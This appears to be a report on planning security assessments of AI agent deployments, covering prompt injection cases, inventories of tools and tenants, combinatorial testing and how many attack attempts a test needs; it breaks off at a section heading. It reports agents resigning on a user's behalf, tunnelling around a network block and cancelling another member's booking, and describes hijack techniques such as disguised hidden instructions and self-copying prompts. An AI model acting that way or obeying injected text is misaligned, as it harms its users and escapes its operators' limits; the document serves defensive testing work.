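# How long it takes to assess an AI agent deployment, and what a short assessment can show

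## What is assessed and what an assessment can claim

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. With the right tools, it can send an email, change a database record or pay an invoice itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as capable of "taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments" in a request for information reported by MeriTalk.

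Organisations often have someone spend one or two weeks assessing AI agents before putting them to work. An assessment is any time-limited examination of a deployment's safety or security, by people or programs. A deployment is the whole system of agents, tools, data stores, permissions and users. How much an assessment of that length can establish depends on the size of the deployment and, even more, on what the organisation wants to claim afterwards.

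### One hostile email

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an attacker sends a user an email. The email tells any agent that reads it to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent in the Atlas web browser to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this task, the agent finds the attacker's email and follows its instructions. It resigns on the user's behalf and never writes the out-of-office reply.

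This case illustrates most of the basic terms. The connections that let the agent read the mailbox and send from it are tool integrations. The inbox is an untrusted source, a channel through which an outsider can put text before an agent. OpenAI's list of such channels also includes attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. The attacker's text is a prompt injection, meaning text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because it arrived in content that the agent read. If the same system handled mail for several firms, each firm would be a tenant, a customer or business unit whose data must stay separate from everyone else's. An assessor would then also have to find out whether an email to one firm could make the agent reveal another firm's records.

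OpenAI staged its case, but *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A model predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. They can make prompt injection harder by training the model to prefer its proper instructions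 or by marking off the outside text, but David C thinks a complete fix may never come. OpenAI also expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

It is more useful to pay an assessor to find out how hard an agent is to hijack, and what the attacker would gain, than to find out whether anyone can hijack it, because the safe assumption is that someone can. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who knows only the victim's email address and controls only the text of the emails. Even this attacker can do as much damage as the agent's permissions allow, so hijacking an agent that may search, send and delete mail lets the attacker do all three.

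### Four kinds of assessment

Four rather different activities are called assessment, and people can easily mistake a good result in one for a good result in another.

In a design and configuration review, the assessors mostly read. They go through architecture diagrams, permission settings and logs, and work out what the agent could do if an attacker controlled it. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, NIST's general guide to the subject, call this kind of work examination. They consider it more likely than testing to find weaknesses in policy and configuration, and it typically leaves the running system undisturbed. A short public example is Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a list of seven questions for an agent's owner:

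- Does the agent have its own identity, with narrow credentials?
- Does it keep a clear record of its actions, inputs and outputs?
- Do people oversee actions that involve critical systems and sensitive data?
- Does the underlying model have built-in safeguards against attack?
- Do policy guardrails limit misuse of data and systems?
- Does anything screen incoming requests and outgoing responses?
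- Has anyone tested the agent against prompt injection?

Google offers the list for information only. Seven yeses would mean that the owner believes the safeguards exist.

A proper review goes further and can establish what an attacker could do through the agent. David C describes the worst case of prompt injection as whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. An assessor can work out much of that from the permissions, without sending any hostile emails. Suppose that a refund tool pays out at most 50 euros per call, and that the payment system's own code enforces the limit. Then no wording of an email will make one call pay out 500 euros. Ten calls might, so a careful reviewer checks for that too. A review does not show whether the controls work as designed.

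Adversarial testing means attacking the system, with permission, to test its defences. Penetration testing is the older term and refers to attempts to break into a technical system. AI developers prefer the term red teaming, in which a team plays the adversary, but they use it loosely. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) find no consensus on its scope and complain that most of the effort goes into flaws in the model alone and neglects the system around it. That complaint matters to buyers. In the resignation case, the fault lay equally in the model's credulity and in a mail tool that sent a letter based on something the agent had just read. Testing the model by itself would have missed the problem with the mail tool.

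A practitioners' account on Mondaq, a site for professional articles, illustrates what testing a whole system can find. Starting with only the ordinary chat window of a consumer assistant, the testers gained full control of the agent's backend environment. They then had the agent compose a message designed to hijack a second agent. The writers sell such tests and do not name the product, so their account is evidence that this can happen, but not of how often. Adversarial testing produces a list of attacks that worked, with the steps to repeat them.

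A fixed benchmark uses a standard set of attacks instead of relying on the tester's ingenuity. AgentDojo, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank. Each scenario pairs a user's legitimate task with a malicious task hidden in the data, and the agent counts as hijacked if it completes the malicious one. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. Two models, or two versions of one agent, can go through the same scenarios, so the benchmark is well suited to comparisons. It still needs maintenance; for *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and extending it. The rate covers only known attacks on simulated tools, so it does not measure flaws in a company's own refund tool.

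An audit of a management system instead assesses the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify against it. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, such standards focus on organisational practices and processes, while laws such as the EU AI Act target individual AI systems. An auditor might ask whether the company has a procedure for testing its agents and whether its staff follow it. A certificate means that the management system met the standard, but the company's agents may still take actions they shouldn't, such as resigning on a user's behalf.

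Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to combine techniques, since none gives a complete picture alone. For an agent deployment, the obvious combination is review and adversarial testing. Reviewers identify where a hijack would do the most harm, and testers then try to hijack the agent there. These are also the two methods whose length is debatable. A benchmark run is mostly machine time, and management-system audits have published rules for their length, listed in iTeh's catalogue entry as an annex to ISO/IEC 42006.

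### Finding a fault and finding none

If a tester sends an agent a hostile email and the agent forwards a customer's file to an outside address, the deployment has a fault, and the tester can show how it came about. That finding holds even if the agent resists every later attack.

Suppose a tester sends an agent 200 hostile emails over a week and the agent ignores them all. This shows that this tester, with these attacks and this much time, did not get the agent to leak a file. The broader claim that "no email makes this agent leak a file" covers every email anyone could write, so 200 failed attempts can't establish it.

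Results of this kind depend heavily on which attacks are used. Wu and colleagues tried attack templates from earlier research on email agents, and they succeeded in 4.58 to 8.13 per cent of attempts. An attack that the researchers designed around the way email agents work succeeded in 73.54 per cent of 480 controlled trials and hijacked all 63 real applications in the study. A tester who made only a dozen attempts with the templates might well have seen them all fail and written a reassuring report. CAISI found a similar gap when testing a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest one that a red team built for that model succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Those figures are old, but the problem persists in later models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition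 in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

The results of an assessment depend on the testers' persistence as well as their skill. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs researchers sent emails with hidden instructions to Manus, a commercial agent with access to Gmail. At first the agent's safeguard recognised the instructions as malicious and warned the owner. A tester short of time could have stopped there and recorded that the control worked. Salt Labs kept trying disguises until one ran as code in the agent's environment, and the warning came only afterwards. The flaw has since been fixed, but only because the researchers kept testing after the safeguard first succeeded. Scarfone and colleagues observe that lack of time often narrows the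 scope of testing, while attackers take whatever time they need.

This asymmetry has limits. A single successful attack can count for little if the tester had access that no outsider has, or if the harm is slight. CAISI's test tasks range from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to running a malicious program, so CAISI recommends looking at each task's success rate separately. If the 200 emails were varied and skilful, their failure makes it less likely that an easy attack exists, and a simple calculation can estimate how much less likely. That calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones already tried, but a competent attacker will try something different.

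### Days, coverage and assurance

"A two-week assessment" can describe very different amounts of work. Calendar time is the span from the first day to the last. A tester-day is one day's work by one tester, so ten tester-days could be one person working for two working weeks or two people working for one. Calendar time also includes periods when nobody is testing, for instance while the client creates accounts or repairs a test system that an attack has broken.

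Only some tester-days go into attacks. Scarfone and colleagues divide an assessment into planning, execution, and analysis and reporting. If planning and the report take three days out of ten, the client has bought seven days of examination and testing. A quotation that gives only the number of weeks doesn't show how that time is divided.

The work produces coverage, which people often mistake for assurance. Coverage is the share of a stated list of things to test that the assessors tested, at a stated depth. Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about the deployment. A tester who sends one stock attack at each of an agent's tools has covered the whole list of tools, at a depth of one attempt, but has given almost no assurance that the agent resists hijacking. A reviewer can also give strong assurance without attempting any attacks, for example by confirming that the agent has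 no route to the payment system, direct or through another tool, so a hostile email cannot make the agent move money through that system. The reviewer has to check the agent's actual access, because the testers on Mondaq often find that an agent can do more than its makers intended.

Assessment results also go out of date. OpenAI gave all Atlas users a newly trained model in response to what its automated attacker found. After that, any earlier test result, good or bad, applied to an agent that Atlas users no longer had.

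### Two deployments and one question

From here on, this report uses two invented deployments as examples. Deployment A belongs to a small online shop and has one agent, which reads customers' emails, opens web pages, looks up orders, sends replies and issues refunds. Outsiders can get text to the agent through an email or a web page.

Deployment B belongs to a company that runs customer service for 30 client firms. The deployment has eight agents with ten tools each, but some agents use the same tools, so there are 40 distinct tools. The agents pass work to one another over 12 links and keep records in four data stores that the client firms share. Outsiders can reach the deployment through email, web chat, uploaded files, web pages, calendar invitations and shared documents.

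| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 8 |
| Tools per agent | 5 | 10 |
| Distinct tools | 5 | 40 |
| Untrusted sources | 2 | 6 |
| Agent-to-agent links | 0 | 12 |
| Tenants | 1 | 30 |
| Data stores shared between tenants | 0 | 4 |

B has eight times as many agents and distinct tools as A, but testing it takes more than eight times as much work, because a hostile file can enter through one agent and cause harm through another.

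Whether about ten tester-days are enough depends on the deployment and on the claim the assessment is meant to support. For A, the shop might want to know whether an outsider can get a refund by writing a clever email. One success proves that it can happen, and may take an afternoon. If the shop wants to state that standard attacks succeed less than 5 per cent of the time, the testers can work out in advance how many attempts they need. For B, the company would probably like to tell its 30 clients that no client's records can ever reach another client. That claim covers every route through the 12 links and four shared stores, and every text that anyone might send through them.

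## Counting what agents, tools and tenants add

Testers can't plan tests for every route through deployment B until someone has listed the routes. The number of agents is a poor substitute for that list. An agent that only searches public help pages needs much less attention than one that reads strangers' emails and pays refunds. Two agents that pass work to each other also need tests that two separate agents don't.

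### From an architecture to a list

The first job is an inventory. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), by a law firm that tests agents for clients, describes mapping an agent's tools, permissions, stored state and integrations before attacking anything. The security practitioner devansh, in *AI pentest scoping playbook*, lists more than 80 questions to settle first. Some of them concern the model's training, which a company that rents its model usually can't answer. For a deployment like A or B, a shorter inventory will do:

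- every agent, with the account it acts under and whether it can start further agents
- every tool, with what it reads, changes or sends, and any limit that the tool's own code enforces
- the permissions that each agent needs for its job, next to the permissions it has
- every memory or data store, with who writes to it, who reads from it and how long entries last
- every untrusted source, with the agents that read it
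- every link over which one agent passes text or work to another, with its direction
- every store, account or log that tenants share

Comparing the permissions an agent needs with those it holds can change the inventory a lot. SRLabs' *AI Security*, a testing firm's description of its services, gives an illustrative example of a support assistant that needs to read the ticket a user has opened and search the public help articles. Its credentials also let it read every ticket in the tenant, read the internal wiki and call the interface that manages user accounts, and one of those credentials works outside the application. An inventory based on the assistant's credentials would list six capabilities, compared with two if it were based on the assistant's job.

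Tool descriptions count as sources, because an agent chooses a tool by reading a short text written by the tool's supplier. SRLabs checks each description against what the tool does, because a tool with a poisoned description can return correct results while forwarding data elsewhere. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) examines a related attack, tool squatting, in which an attacker registers a tool deceptively or misrepresents what it does.

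The assessor then traces where outside text can go:

1. Pick one untrusted source and mark every agent that reads it.
2. Mark every store that those agents can write to and every agent to which they can pass work.
3. Mark every agent that reads a marked store.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.
5. List every tool that a marked agent can call.

Text from the chosen source could influence any tool on the resulting list. Each source and tool pair counts as one source-to-tool path, even if the text could travel between them in several ways.

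Suppose one of B's agents handles scheduling. It reads calendar invitations and writes appointment notes to a shared store, and a billing agent reads those notes before it issues refunds. A stranger's calendar invitation can therefore influence a refund, even though the scheduling agent has no access to payments. Someone who examined the scheduling agent alone would miss this route, but the trace finds it because it follows the text through the store.

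Tracing can also shorten the list. If B's calendar invitations and shared documents reached only one agent, and that agent passed nothing on, each of those two sources could influence 10 tools instead of 40, and B would have 180 paths instead of 240. A company that removes an unnecessary link or write permission before the assessment reduces both testing time and risk.

### What grows, and how fast

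The table gives the counts for both deployments, assuming every source can reach every tool. In the formulas, *k* is the number of tools per agent and *m* is the number of tenants. The sequences use each tool at most once.

| What to count | Formula | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | agents × *k* | 5 | 80 |
| Source-to-tool paths | sources × distinct tools | 10 | 240 |
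| Ordered tool pairs within an agent | agents × *k* × (*k* − 1) | 20 | 720 |
| Three-tool sequences within an agent | agents × *k* × (*k* − 1) × (*k* − 2) | 60 | 5,760 |
| Ordered tenant pairs | *m* × (*m* − 1) | 0 | 870 |

The pairs are ordered because the sequence of two actions can determine whether they do harm. An agent that looks up a customer's order and then emails a stranger can leak the customer's address in that email, which it couldn't do if it sent the email before the lookup.

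Tool permissions grow linearly, so reviewing twice as many takes about twice as long. The number of paths is proportional to the number of sources times the number of tools, so doubling both quadruples the number of paths. Tool pairs grow roughly with the square of the number of tools per agent, and three-tool sequences with the cube. If one agent goes from 10 tools to 20, its ordered pairs rise from 90 to 380 and its three-tool sequences from 720 to 6,840.

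Adding agents creates less to assess than adding tools does, as long as the agents stay separate. Sixteen agents with ten tools each have twice as many pairs and sequences as eight such agents. The number of pairs therefore depends heavily on how a company distributes its tools. B's 80 tool permissions make 720 ordered pairs when eight agents hold ten each, but would make 1,520 if four agents held 20 each and 320 if 16 agents held five each.

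But B's agents are linked. If work can pass from any agent to any other over the 12 links, any of the 40 tools can follow any other, which gives 1,560 ordered pairs and 59,280 sequences of three different tools.

No reviewer will test 59,280 sequences by hand, and most of them are harmless. SRLabs says prompt injection needs three things to cause damage, which are access to private data, untrusted content that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. A reviewer can use these conditions to pick out the dangerous pairs. In deployment A, the mailbox and the order lookup read private data. The reply tool can send data out, and so can the web browser, since a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. That leaves 4 of the 20 ordered pairs as possible leaks. But the SRLabs conditions fit leaks better than other kinds of harm. A refund tool can do damage without sending data out,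 so the reviewer has to add it to the list separately.

The reviewer's knowledge of the tools limits how good the shortlist can be. ZwillGen warns that a function that looks safe alone can become unsafe when combined with others. Spending some time on sequences outside the shortlist also makes sense, because *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) found that larger sets of machine-generated tests kept revealing new unsafe patterns of tool calls, though with diminishing gains. Each sequence on the shortlist also needs more than one attempt, because an agent may resist an attack once and obey it the next time.

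### Thirty tenants

Any of B's 30 client firms could see the records of any of the other 29, which makes 870 ordered pairs. Four shared stores bring the total to 3,480 combinations of store and pair. Testing them all would be a waste of time if a single mechanism separates all the clients' records.

For example, every request to a data store might pass through the same piece of code, which adds the client's identifier from the login. The code ignores anything the agent writes, so a hijacked agent can't change the identifier. The testers can create two fictitious clients, give each one a recognisable record, and try to fetch each record while working as the other client. If both attempts fail, and the testers confirm by reading the code that the identifier blocked them, the result applies to every client that the code handles in the same way.

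Tenants are in the same tenant class if the same mechanism, with the same settings, keeps their data separate. The work then depends on the number of shared stores and classes. If B's clients fell into three classes, there would be 12 combinations of store and class to test. A cautious assessor would also check whether a client in one class can read the records of a client in another. That makes nine combinations of reader class and owner class for each store, or 36 in total, which is about one per cent of 3,480.

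The shortcut fails when tenants differ more than they appear to. A client with a custom integration, such as a connection to its own order system, may have code that skips the common check, so that client needs its own class. If administrators set permissions separately for each tenant, 30 clients can have 30 different sets of permissions. In that case, a program can compare the settings and sort the clients into classes before testing starts.

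Shared memory is harder to deal with. If an agent keeps notes from its work for one client and consults them while working for another, a filter on the database won't help, because the agent already has the information.

A shared store can also do harm when every access check works. The consulting firm Milliman built a demonstration agent that helps people book holidays in Cornwall (*Securing AI agents*, 2026). In one test, a hotel owner added a false official notice to the hotel's own database entry, saying that the authorities had suspended the licences of the other hotels in Newquay. When another user asked which hotels were available there, the agent named only that one and repeated the false claim. The owner was allowed to edit the entry and the user was allowed to see it, so a tester who only checked whether one user could read another's private data would have found nothing wrong.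 Each shared store therefore needs a second test, to check whether text from one tenant can steer the agent while it works for another.

Relying on one mechanism also means a single fault can expose everyone. Milliman recounts a February 2026 breach of Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. An autonomous agent got in through an ordinary SQL injection, behind 22 access points that required no login. In under two hours it extracted 46.5 million chat messages and the credentials of 57,000 users. A careful test of the access points could have found the fault directly, while comparing users pair by pair would have been slow. Assessors who use the shortcut should spend some of the time they save testing the mechanism itself.

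Messages can also carry an attack from one user to another without any shared store. In the case ZwillGen described on Mondaq in July 2026, the testers aimed the consumer assistant's hijacking message at another user's agent. They first removed the assistant's safety instructions, which were in ordinary text files that its own account could edit. The testers call the message a proof of concept, so it is evidence of a possible route between users, not of an actual leak. ZwillGen revised its own page on 28 August 2026, and the page no longer describes the compromise. If B's client firms have agents that can email one another, email still belongs on the list of things the tenants share.

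### Nine configurations for forty switches

Settings add cases to assess even faster than tools do. An operator may be able to turn on or off an agent's memory, its web access or the human approval of refunds. Forty such settings allow more than a trillion configurations, and an attack might work in only some of them.

Software testers handle this problem with combinatorial interaction testing, which is based on the observation that a fault usually depends on a few settings rather than all of them at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), reports that 67 per cent of the failures in a NASA database system were each triggered by a single setting or input value, 93 per cent by a combination of at most two, and 98 per cent by at most three. *Combinatorial Testing and Covering Arrays* (Moura) cites a study of 109 cases in which tests of every pair of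 settings could have detected 97 per cent of the flaws.

Across the domains that NIST examined, no failure needed more than six factors. Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive", as it comes from only six studies. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults, or more, and consider it insufficient for critical software.

The saving is large because each test covers many pairs at once. Forty on/off options make 780 pairs of options, and each pair has four possible combinations of settings (both on, both off, and either one on alone). Nine configurations are enough to cover all 3,120 combinations. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the general rule. For *k* options, the number of configurations needed is the smallest *n* for which

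C(*n* − 1, ⌈*n*/2⌉) ≥ *k*

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Eight configurations can handle C(7, 4) = 35 options, which is too few, but nine can handle C(8, 5) = 56.

Nine configurations are enough to cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of options. In the first configuration, the tester switches everything off, so every pair is off together at least once. In the other eight, the tester switches each option on exactly five times, using a different set of five configurations for each option. Any two sets of five drawn from the eight must overlap, so both options are on together at least once. Since the two sets differ but are the same size, each option is also on at least once while the other is off.

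The number of tests grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. It grows much faster with the size of the combinations the tester wants to cover. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a panel with 34 switches, which has 17 billion possible settings. Covering every combination of settings for any three switches takes 33 tests, and for any four it takes 85.

The testers can run the same set of attacks in each of the nine configurations. At least one configuration has memory on and human approval off, so the testers can find an attack that works only with that combination. This is most useful when clients choose their own settings, because the nine configurations cover every pair of settings that a future client might choose.

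### Why attacks don't compress as well

Nine configurations cover pairs of settings, but attacks are written text, which doesn't come with the short list of values that combinatorial testing needs for each factor. Kuhn and colleagues recommend keeping each list below eight or ten values. Testers shorten a list by grouping values that the program should treat alike. For example, if a rule applies outside office hours, 4:00 and 7:03 in the morning are interchangeable, so testing one of them is enough.

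Hostile emails don't fall into such groups. The Manus agent recognised hidden instructions in one disguise but ran them in another. A tester could define a factor called "style of attack", with the values polite, urgent and disguised, and combine each style with every setting. That would fill the table, but each style would stand for countless emails that nobody had tried. *M³-Test* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, makes the more general point that the method's guarantees depend on how the tester divides the inputs into factors. It therefore judges a set of tests by the failures they expose as well as by their coverage.

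The evidence for combinatorial testing also comes mostly from accidental failures. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that the method assumes most failures need only a few interacting factors. A fault that needs five unusual conditions at once may never cause a problem by accident, but an attacker who learns of it can create all five on purpose. Rare combinations therefore deserve more attention in a security test than their share of accidental failures suggests.

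The order in which an agent calls its tools causes a different difficulty. NIST has a version of the method for sequences, which in theory suits agents well. Kuhn and colleagues show that 14 runs can cover all 720 ordered sequences of three events drawn from ten, provided that each run includes all ten events. Each of B's eight agents has ten tools, and so has 720 sequences of three different tools. If every run used all ten tools, 14 runs per agent, or 112 in total, could cover the deployment's 5,760 sequences.

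NIST used this approach on a system in which people connected devices to a laptop by hand and could follow whatever order the test plan gave them. An agent chooses its own next step, so if a tester asks it to call ten tools in a given order, it may skip one, repeat another or stop. A run that follows the plan shows only that the tools can work in that order, not that an attacker's text could get the agent to call them that way. The 14 runs are therefore a good check on the tools' own code, for example whether a refund goes through before an identity check, but a poor substitute for testing with attacks.

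Testers also have to determine whether the agent failed. In Milliman's exercise, an attacker slipped a false system instruction into a conversation and added a story of personal hardship. The agent then said it had added a free night to the booking, but a tester would have to check the booking record to know whether it had. Such checks add time to every test, however well chosen.

### Faults that appear only between agents

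Testing B's eight agents one at a time would leave the 12 links untested, which experiments suggest is a serious gap. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites research in which models that resist a malicious instruction given directly comply when the same request comes from another agent. An agent can therefore pass every test with hostile emails and still follow a malicious instruction that another agent passes on from such an email.

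Some attacks are designed to spread between agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) summarises 2024 work by Lee and Tiwari on "prompt infection", in which the injected text includes an instruction to copy itself into messages to other agents. In systems using GPT-4o, these attacks caused harmful actions, such as leaking data, more than 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figure is a poor guide to what B's agents would do.

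The same paper describes an experiment by Cohen and colleagues (2025) with a simulated company email system. Each email client had a language model that could retrieve earlier messages, and a self-copying prompt extracted confidential data from one client after another. The prompt's success depended on the model and the retrieval settings, which is a good reason to repeat attacks between agents in several configurations.

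Manipulated images, like text, can spread between agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews an experiment called Agent Smith, in which researchers placed such an image in one agent's memory and it spread through a simulated population as the agents interacted in pairs. The paper also cites a finding that defences against spreading can make agents worse at working together. A company might loosen these defences to get its work done, so assessors should test the settings it uses every day.

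Most of these experiments took place in systems that researchers had built or simulated, and their success rates don't carry over to a particular company's deployment. The conditions for the attacks are more useful to an assessor. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) names three: agents pass messages to one another, they share assumptions about whom to trust, and nothing checks the messages at the boundary between them. A reviewer can look for these conditions on each of B's 12 links by reading the code and the agents' instructions. This work grows only linearly with the number of links, and testers can use the results to decide which links to attack first.

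A diagram of links may still be incomplete. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how harmful content can pass between agents that have no direct relationship. For instance, one agent may add a tool to a public registry, where other agents later find and use it. The trace includes this path if the inventory lists the registry as a store that outsiders can write to.

### What the counts leave out

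Two deployments with identical counts can need very different amounts of work, partly because one may have write access and the other may not. Milliman's testers talked the booking agent into inserting false records and adding a column to the hotel database. A tool that changes data can cause harm that lasts after the conversation ends, and an attacker can use it to deliver text through a trusted data store. Write access also slows testing, because someone has to restore the data between attempts.

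Standing credentials, which remain valid even when the agent has no task that needs them, can make the agent's behaviour almost irrelevant. SRLabs examined a publicly reachable company assistant whose developers had left a debugging mode switched on. That mode opened a route through administrative credentials to the assistant's identity tokens, without involving the language model at any point. SRLabs stresses that this is a single case and that nobody yet knows how common such routes are. The case does explain why the firm tests configuration and identity before the model.

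A list of tools is less reliable when the agent acts autonomously. ZwillGen describes an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book beyond the permitted period. Without being told to, it also tried a cancellation function on another member, which moved its own user up the waiting list. An inventory might have listed "book a class" and missed the power to cancel other people's places.

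The problem is worse when an agent can run commands on a computer, because the inventory would count this as one tool even though the agent can use it to run almost any program. In the account on Mondaq, the assistant found a network route blocked and tried several tunnelling services until it got around the block. The assessor should record which files, networks and credentials the commands can reach, since the number of possible tool sequences is no longer very informative.

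Long conversations add work too. Milliman's agent refused a request for weather outside its permitted regions, then granted the request when the user's next message tied it to a travel question. A test that sends one message and records the refusal would miss this. If the agent remembers earlier conversations, the testers may also have to plant something in its memory one day and check the effect on another.

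Finally, counting takes longer when the documentation is poor. If the company has an accurate diagram and a current list of permissions, the assessors can check a sample and begin. Otherwise, they have to work out from code, logs and the agents' behaviour which tools exist and who can write to which store. According to devansh, a company that can't answer the scoping questions doesn't understand its system well enough to commission a meaningful test. For B, the assessors might have to trace 80 tool permissions, 12 links and four shared stores before the first attack, and any estimate in tester-days has to include that work.

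## How many attempts each test needs

A language model usually picks each next token partly at random, so an agent can ignore a hostile email once and obey the same email an hour later. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran attacks that had already worked on the same models, and many failed the second time. On the Claude and GPT models, the reruns worked at least half the time.

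If an attack works half the time, a tester who tries it once is as likely to miss it as to find it. Five attempts cut the chance of missing it to about 3 per cent. Most attacks on recent models succeed far less than half the time, so they need many more attempts.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and no attempt affects the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

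1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5 per cent, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, and 59 attempts give 95 per cent. The number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of 1 − *p*, rounded up. The 95 per cent level is a convention, and 99 per cent needs about 50 per cent more attempts.

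The formula also gives an upper bound on the success rate when every attempt has failed. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would have a 5 per cent chance, so the tester solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

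If an agent ignores all 200 hostile emails in a test, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that emails of this kind succeed less than 1.5 per cent of the time. An attacker who sent 1,000 of them might still succeed up to 15 times.

Deployment A's owner wanted to state that standard attacks succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. Supporting that claim takes 59 attempts without a success, or 93 if the plan allows for one success.

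The rule also helps interpret perfect scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. That result is impressive, but the rule gives an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the attack success rate in scenarios like those, or about one in 43.

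### What 272,000 attempts found

To plan a test, the assessor needs a realistic value for *p*. A good public source is the competition that CAISI described, which Dziemian and colleagues report in full. The security firm Gray Swan ran it over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. All of these models are now at least one generation old.

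In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shop's systems, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. The participant wrote text that the agent would come across while working. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

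In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply hid it from the user. An attack usually counted as successful only if both were true. By this standard, 8,648 attempts, or 3.2 per cent, succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025).

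For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. The curves did not flatten, as they should have if participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. But Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so someone with a working attack could change a few words and score again. In one template, participants told the agent that it was inside a simulated "holodeck" with a control panel, and near-identical versions worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The steady rise is therefore strong evidence that further attempts kept succeeding, but much weaker evidence that people kept finding new kinds of attack.

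The rates come from conditions that mostly favoured the attackers. Participants could read the full conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked model vendors to switch off any additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. A real attacker may get several turns, which the competition did not test.

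Effort was also uneven, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Each attack ran only once against its target, so some attacks recorded as failures might have succeeded on a second run.

### The bill for A and B

At a success rate of 8.5 per cent, a tester needs 34 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At 0.5 per cent, the tester needs 598. The simplest plan is to repeat those attempts on every source-to-tool path, of which A has 10 and B has 240.

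| Attempts for a 95% chance on each path | Rate of 8.5% | Rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One path | 34 | 598 |
| Deployment A, 10 paths | 340 | 5,980 |
| Deployment B, 240 paths | 8,160 | 143,520 |

The competition's 464 participants made an average of about 585 attempts each. At the lower rate, A would need as many attempts as ten average participants made, and B as many as 245, which is more than half of all the attempts in the competition.

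Even then, B's owner couldn't claim to have found every weak path. If all 240 paths had a success rate of 0.5 per cent, the testers would expect no successes on about 12 of them. They would need about 1,700 attempts per path to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success on every path.

An organisation that switches to a more resistant model is safer, but its testers need more attempts to find the weaknesses that remain. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a single-attempt success rate of 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 in July 2026, from the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. At that rate, the formula gives 1,497 attempts for each path.

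No buyer will pay for 143,520 attempts by hand, and if programs make the attempts, someone still has to check the results. But the total rests on assumptions that don't hold. Some paths are weaker than others, testers learn from their failures, and they can use evidence from one path to learn about another.

### When paths differ

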